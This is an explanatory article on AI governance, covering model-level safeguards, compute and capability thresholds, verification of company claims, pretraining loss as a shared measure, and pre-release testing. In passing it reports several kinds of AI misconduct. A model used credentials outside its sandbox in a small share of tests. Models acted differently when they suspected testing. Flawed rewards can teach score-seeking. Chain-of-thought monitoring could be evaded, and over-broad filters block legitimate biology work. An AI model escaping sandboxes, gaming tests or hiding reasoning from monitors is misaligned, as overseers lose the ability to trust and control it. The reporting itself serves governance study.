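# Coordination and verification in AI governance beyond the safety of single models

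## What model-level safety covers

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and technical checks that people use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. For the most capable systems, most of these measures deal with one model at a time. A company trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and adds protections based on the results, usually before anyone outside the company can use it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this model-level governance and defines it as governance measures informed by a model's capability profile, meaning what the model can do and how well. Export controls on AI chips and legal protection for whistleblowers fall outside the definition because neither depends on a particular model's abilities.

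The approach follows from the cost of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most expensive stage of training requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few companies can pay for that, and a rule that binds them also affects much of what everyone else builds on their models.

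### Models, services and who runs them

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run it. An application wraps one or more models in other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an application that connects several models to a chat window and web access. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts at a task. A deployed service is an application running for specific customers at a given time, with a specific set of weights and settings. Running a trained model is called inference, and for a deployed service it happens in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers.

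A November 2026 release shows why the distinctions matter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are "the same underlying model". Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks, and that Anthropic then supplies an answer from a different model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. The same weights therefore support two services with quite different levels of danger, and a single Fable customer may receive output from three sets of weights, so a statement that "the model passed its tests"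 could refer to any of these arrangements.

Several kinds of actor are involved in such a service. A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest current capability, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as within one year of the state of the art. A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out computing. Fable 5.2, for example, reaches customers through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as well as Anthropic's own platforms. A deployer uses a model in a product, such as a retailer's customer-service chatbot built on another company's model, and the user is the person who types the question. States write the rules and run their own testing bodies, and many also see AI as economically and strategically important. These roles overlap. Google trains frontier models and also rents out computers that run a competitor's model.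 *Frontier AI Auditing* also counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends the abilities of a model that somebody else trained, so a deployer can become a developer.

### From training to monitoring

Pre-training gives a base model broad knowledge, and post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising others. Developers add some protection during post-training by teaching models to decline certain requests. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic also limited gains in research skills that could speed up AI development itself, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic says the model performs roughly as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas.

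To test a model for dangerous abilities, testers can give it a fixed set of tasks, act as attackers (red-teaming), or run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most the model can do. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right tools or instructions. Outsiders sometimes take part. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release.

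The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a specified ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents that set out how they would manage such risks. These documents typically make if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain measures if a model has a certain ability. Uncertainty about whether a model has the ability can be enough to trigger the measures. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

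Model-level safety covers refusals trained into the weights, filters and access controls around the model, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, states that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. Anthropic tuned the filters conservatively and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

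Releasing a model can mean selling access while keeping the weights, letting anyone download the weights, or using the model only inside the company. A company's decision about release can change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version whose underlying model was no weaker. That release depended on new safeguards working and staying switched on.

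Once customers start using Fable, its safeguards monitor for patterns of misuse across many requests, since a single request may reveal little. For some customers, this means Anthropic retains data for 30 days, but an arrangement in private testing lets large customers run the automated checks on records kept in their own infrastructure.

### Three ways the chain weakens

All of this depends on the developer finding a dangerous ability before release and being able to address it. Goemans and colleagues name three ways this can fail.

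Elicitation failure occurs when testers miss an ability that users later bring out. Goemans and colleagues focus mainly on this failure and attribute it to non-model gains, which are improvements from more inference, better scaffolds or restricted data with no change to the base model. Models' suspicion of being tested adds to the difficulty. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed it more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

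Mitigation failure means that the developer knows about a model's ability but cannot contain it. One example is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can reproduce the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic describes illicit distillation of its models as industrial in scale. The company has reported countermeasures that cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99% but do not stop the collection entirely.

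Overhang cost is the expected harm from failing to elicit a particular ability. It is easy to confuse with elicitation failure, but it measures how much harm a miss would do, not how likely a miss is. If testers overlook one ability in twenty, that hardly matters when the hidden abilities only improve advertising copy, but it matters a great deal when one of them might disable a hospital's computers. Testing can therefore give less protection as models become stronger, even if it misses abilities at the same rate.

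One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold or amount of inference can achieve, so it remains the right place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this, and acknowledge that many of the best-known demonstrations of scaffolding used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that the abilities available to everyone keep rising, so more people could do serious damage even if the frontier does not move. They want to add rules for applications, organisations, agents and cloud providers without replacing the existing ones.

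### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email may tell its recipient that a project deadline is close and that a document needs attention. The harm lies in the attachment or the linked web page, not in the text, and the person who asks a model to write the email need not show it either one. To refuse phishing emails reliably, a model would have to refuse legitimate emails too. Better prompts or training would not help, because the model never receives the information that distinguishes a criminal's request from a marketing department's.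 The defences that do work, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, operate on the recipient's side.

The two authors apply their claim mainly to misuse, and with less force to accidents or bias. They also grant that some outputs, most plainly sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that models should refuse to produce those. O'Keefe (2024), in *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that safety is a property of the model in the sense that the model is sometimes the sensible place to intervene. Other interventions belong in the application or in the setting where people use it, and a blanket rule for or against intervening at the model does not help anyone choose where to intervene.

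Events since then have favoured O'Keefe on cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite joint work that found little added risk from open models in automated vulnerability detection, the search for exploitable flaws in software. But in November 2026, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the flaws in a benchmark of 1,829 previously published ones, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. This kind of skill is a property of the model and rises from one model to the next. Unlike an email, a working attack on well-defended software is not something everyone can write.

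Biology is less clear-cut. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that a model guaranteed not to help bioterrorists would have to refuse all bioengineering requests, since most of the questions involved are ordinary science. Fable comes close to that by blocking most biology research tasks. Anthropic then had to restore access for legitimate researchers, which it did by checking who they are. Although the danger was in the model's weights, Anthropic needed information from outside the model to tell good uses from bad.

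*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It concluded that tests of a model on its own do not accurately measure the safety of models that will be deployed as agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision.

### Coordination problems and verification problems

Even a flawless test of one model would not solve the problems of coordination and verification. In a coordination problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. A developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure on governments that fear other countries will not adopt comparable measures.

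A verification problem arises when people need to know whether a claim is true, cannot check it themselves, and have reason not to trust whoever is making it. Verification and coordination problems make each other worse. For example, a company might be willing to accept a limit if its rivals did too, but it has little reason to do so if it cannot see whether they are complying.

Evaluation, verification and audit are different activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues use evaluation for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation that operates it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and here it must do so without relying on trust in whoever makes the claim. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and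 may include both evaluation and verification. For example, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and found that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. This was an evaluation. Verification would establish that the model now on sale is the one that scored 3.1%. An auditor might do both, and would also examine how the company decided that 3.1% was acceptable.

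### One statement taken apart

If a company states, "We serve the model that was tested, with its safeguards on, and spend no more than a fixed share of our chips on building stronger models," it is making at least four claims in what sounds like one promise.

| Claim | What a checker must establish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tested the model | Which version, with what tools and how much elicitation | The testers' full report, and a digital fingerprint of the weights they examined |
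| The company serves that same model | The same weights answer requests on every platform | A link between that fingerprint and the weights running in the data centres, ideally a statement signed by the hardware (attestation) |
| The safeguards are on | Which filters, at what settings, for which customers | Configuration records, samples of usage logs, unannounced test requests |
| Chip use stays under the limit | How many chips the company controls, and what each was doing | An inventory that includes rented chips, records of computing jobs, staff interviews |

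"Tested" can mean almost anything, so the claim about testing is harder to verify than it looks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that evaluation reports document details including the system version, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. Without those details, there is no definite record to compare the served model against.

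Safeguards raise a subtler difficulty because they can be "on" to different degrees. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could come from fewer false alarms or from a looser filter, and an outsider can't tell which from the count alone. A claim that safeguards are on also needs to list exceptions, because a company with two services like Fable and Mythos could truthfully make the claim about only one of them.

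The promise about chips is the hardest to check from outside, since nothing a customer sees depends on it. It is also the most loosely worded. Someone has to decide whether "building stronger models" includes using an existing model to write training data for the next one or to run research experiments. A fixed share also lets the amount grow. A company that limits itself to 40% of its chips and doubles its stock from one million to two million can go from 400,000 chips to 800,000 without breaking its promise. The relevant evidence is in internal records, so Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors need to see.

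The statement also applies only to the present. Companies change models and the software around them all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. If an inspection proved all four claims, that would be weak evidence that they still held the following month, unless the checks continued or the evidence was set to become void when something changed.

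## Compute and capability thresholds

Most rules for advanced AI begin with a threshold that separates the models that need special care from the rest. Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, while companies have mostly based theirs on capabilities. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, but can learn what the model can do only once it exists, and only to the extent that testers can elicit its capabilities.

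### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model reads in training. The six is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

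A model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) that trains on 40 trillion tokens (4×10^13) needs 6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^13 = 9.6×10^25 FLOP. This is 4% below 10^26, the threshold used in American law. With 41.7 trillion tokens, the same model would exceed it.

The formula is only approximate. Many models use only part of their weights for each token, so N should count only the active ones, but companies seldom publish that number. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. An operation isn't a fixed amount of work either, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same time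 and report quite different totals if they trained at different precisions.

### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has the lowest threshold of the three main laws. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

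California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with large revenues must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's training data. The model in the example above would be well over the European threshold and just under both American ones.

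Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. The law has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

### How a fixed number ages

A threshold in FLOP stays the same while training methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Ho and other researchers later estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

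If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7×10^25 in one year and 2.8×10^24 in two. On chips that each sustain 4×10^14 operations a second, a 100-day training run for that ability would need about 29,000 chips today but only about 800 in two years. At the slower rate of 2.8-fold a year, the same ability would still take about 1.25×10^25 FLOP after two years. A fixed threshold also comes to correspond to a stronger model. At the faster rate, a developer who uses 10^26 FLOP in two years' time will get a model that would require 3.6×10^27 FLOP today.

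These rates are uncertain, and part of the gain comes from the quality of the training data, which C = 6ND does not measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. This is much slower than either of Ho's estimates, but the study's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and frontier developers have unpublished data and methods.

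In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. As 凤凰网 reports, Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments and for generating training data, but measuring a single training run would not capture that compute.

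The disclosure matters more for California's law than for the EU's. SB 53 requires release reports only for models that meet its definition of a frontier model, so it would not have required them for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less forthcoming company could train equally capable models and publish nothing. Many of the same models would probably meet the EU's threshold, and the Commission could designate the others.

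Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, another Chinese report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. He added that the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

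A lower threshold would help only for a while. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP when the new rule takes effect could need less than 10^25 about 15 months later. Legislators would need to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more small developers and harmless models.

### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is still easy to apply. A developer can calculate how much compute a model will need before training it, and a regulator can check that figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability or on how hard the testers tried. The threshold also exempts the many companies and universities whose models are nowhere near the frontier. A rough number is enough because it is used only to decide which models deserve expensive testing.

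Kaplan's disclosure does not rule out this use. Nesov points out that it covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones (Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5) may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, so an equally capable model would still need about 10^26. If so, the American threshold still applies to the most dangerous models of 2026, but only barely, and another year of similar progress would put models of that capability below it.

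The forum user backslashN raised a concern about several proposals for international agreements, which assume that training a dangerous model requires a computing cluster too large to hide. If training takes less compute than they assume, and the amount keeps shrinking, the number of clusters to monitor keeps growing.

A compute threshold works best as a default, as in the EU, where regulators can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. To do either sensibly, they need other evidence of what the model can do.

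### If-then commitments

Capability thresholds are meant to supply that evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still accept an if-then commitment, because the promised protections are required only once the capability appears. Sixteen companies signed such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

To set a capability threshold, a company has to name the ability in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have used similar wording about novices. Google DeepMind's framework refers more broadly to helping people with low or moderate resources in ways that would lead to severe harm.

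The companies' wordings differ much more for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes a model that developers have used to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The upper level, "Critical", covers fully automated research, and one sign of it would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. A company whose models had doubled its rate of progress would meet Google DeepMind's example but fall well short of OpenAI's sign of a critical capability.

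### From a test score to a decision

A capability threshold is written in words, so someone has to judge whether a numerical test result meets it. The Frontier Model Forum describes an uplift study in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Suppose 12% of the novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. The company then has to decide whether an increase of 18 percentage points amounts to the significant help its threshold describes. It also has to consider whether the simulation resembles a real attack and whether better tools or more practice would have widened the gap.

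In a well-designed framework, the company would make most of this judgment before the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a method from established risk management that pairs two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the protections work. When the first reaches a set value, the second must reach one too. For example, a company might decide that a gap of ten percentage points between the two groups of novices requires filters that block a stated share of expert attacks. Before setting the numbers, the company would state how much risk it is willing to accept and show how the pair keeps the risk below that level. If the protections fell short, the company would pause development or release.

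In practice, much of the judgment comes afterwards, from people who work for the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's policy in 2025 gave the final decision to its chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. These people know the model best, but they are also responsible for the release schedule.

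If-then commitments depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. If a test understates a model's ability, the company may not apply the safeguards it promised for that level of ability.

### Scoring the companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies to find out what the companies promise. They adapted methods from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria in four areas. They scored each company on every criterion, and for each of the 780 scores they gave supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

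Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by using practices that already exist.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
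| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes and checks decisions. Companies could copy much of their governance from other industries. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds, has the lowest ceiling, which suggests nobody yet knows how to do it well.

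Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most of the companies promise only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and leave it unclear who has the final say. Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

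The scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. They mainly measure whether a commitment exists and give less weight to how good it is, and many depend on the assessors' judgment. Comparing a young field with aviation will also almost inevitably produce low scores. The findings on vague wording are more reliable because readers can check the quotations.

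Vague wording matters more now that the frameworks have legal force. Under SB 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law may therefore encourage vague commitments. A company that names an exact score and an exact response takes on a legal risk that a company promising to act "as appropriate" mostly avoids.

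### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

A dispute in late 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, wrote that it "has already been crossed", judging from the policy and METR's investigation inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes her statement along with the investigation's main result, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

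Whether this counts as dramatic depends on what the threshold measures. The October 2024 version of the policy used effective training compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Under that version, acceleration was dramatic if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold in one year. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

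Cotra's conclusion is plausible if progress is measured by benchmark scores. A rate of 1.9 is close to two years of progress in one, and the 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes two. The threshold looks much further away if progress is measured by effective compute. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, compute would have to grow about 170-fold that year for effective compute to increase a thousandfold. Anthropic's own efficiency gains may be well above sixfold, but they would have to be enormous to make up the difference. The baseline also matters, because the investigation used Anthropic's recent pace and the 2024 policy used an earlier one.

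After the investigation came out, the forum user nostalgebraist objected in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that still receives new comments, that a threshold for AI's effect on research should not apply if progress sped up for some other reason. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody attributed that to AI agents doing research, because the agents were too weak then. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled about a year later, which could be the same one-off gain arriving late.

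This explanation fits the timing, but Anthropic's own data suggest that AI now has a substantial role in its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributed in some way to more than 90%. These shares do not directly measure how much faster the research has become, since a model could do a quarter of the tasks and leave the slowest ones to people. The evidence supports Cotra's view that the threshold may have been crossed, but it does not settle the matter. Under the usual logic of if-then commitments, a company that cannot rule out having crossed a threshold should act as if it has.

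### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which shows how well a base model predicts text. This measure is available earlier than a capability test and follows progress more closely than compute does.

Testers measure a model's loss on text that was not in its training data. They look up the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average −ln p. This average is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that number. On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and so a perplexity of about 2.7, as if it had been choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a log-perplexity of 0.761, which gives a perplexity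 of about 2.1.

Small changes in loss have accompanied large changes in ability. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and considers this a reason to track loss. Capability tests can only measure abilities that somebody has thought of. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, while OpenAI has used loss for years.

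Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not pass the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

### How fast loss is falling

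*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's newest internal model, which the fit excludes, has a log-perplexity of 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the recent rate. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68.

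The steep line covers less than a year, and the drop may have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once in a model it finished around March 2026. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

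Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures, which give gw some support. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. This crude comparison suggests that Anthropic's progress became about two and a half times as fast, compared with seven times for OpenAI. Pretraining progress has sped up at both companies, but much of OpenAI's jump looks specific to OpenAI.

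### Comparing loss between developers

The most obvious obstacle to a common limit on loss is that companies measure it on different text, and some text is far easier to predict. Anthropic's Claude 1, from 2023, has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra (0.313 compared with 0.761), even though it is a much weaker model.

Average loss per token can be misleading when models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one model reads a 12-letter passage as three tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another reads it as four tokens with an average loss of 0.6. Both have a total loss of 2.4, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second has a lower average loss. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text removes this difference. If each letter takes one byte to store, both models score about 0.29 bits per byte after the loss is converted to bits.

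Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer. thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider comparisons. Developers would still need a common test set, and once many companies have a copy, it is harder to be sure that none of them has trained on any of it.

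Developers could probably solve these measurement problems if they wanted to. Until they do, each could accept a limit defined in terms of its own past models.

### Abilities that loss does not measure

A more fundamental problem is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of capability. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses, and Kaplan makes it the first objection. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

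| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

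Kaplan also expects companies to distort the loss figure once it limits them. Some ordinary training choices make loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would give up nothing by making these choices. But to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining could make models less safe, because companies would put smaller base models through more reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards in that stage can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its users want. Anthropic rated four recent models for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where a lower score is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. IT之家's *Anthropic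 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's caveat that the models' awareness of being tested complicates this result. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. A better base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the monitoring models will improve too. Four models from one company are not enough to show which risk is greater.

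The two proposals overlap. Pachocki never asked for a limit on loss alone, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, together with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. They disagree mainly about which measure should be grounds for stopping a company. The comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 supports Kaplan's choice, although a company can measure a model's capability index only after building the model. Someone other than the developer will have to check either measure, but so far every published loss figure for a frontier model has come from the company that trained it.

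## What testing before release can and cannot show

Companies and governments usually test a model against capability thresholds shortly before its release. Failure in such a test is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than success is that the model has it, and this evidence weakens further once other people start finding new ways to use the model.

### From a threat scenario to a score

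A test begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm with the model and how. For example, a small criminal group might break into a company's network to steal commercial research. Testers turn the scenario into tasks with a clear result. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. A cyber range is a larger simulation in which an attack takes many steps.

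The testers then decide how much effort to put into elicitation, including which tools and instructions to give the model, how many attempts it gets, and how many tokens it can use in each. They usually remove safeguards too, because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. AISI gives its findings to the developers, who can strengthen their safeguards before release, but it has no power to approve or ban a model.

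The score is usually the share of attempts that succeed. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two cyber ranges in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the other, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, and no model had completed that one before.

Estimating real-world risk from a test score takes judgment. A 30% success rate may be enough for a group that can attack a hundred companies and needs only a few successes, even if it sounds low for a group with a single target. A simulation may also lack the people who defend a real company's network.

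### What a failed attempt proves

Until May 2026, no model had completed the Cooling Tower test. A failure like this is good evidence of safety only if the testers made enough attempts and got close to the best performance the model was capable of.

Making enough attempts is the easier condition to meet. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.8^10). At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. A hundred failures out of a hundred lower that limit to about 3%.

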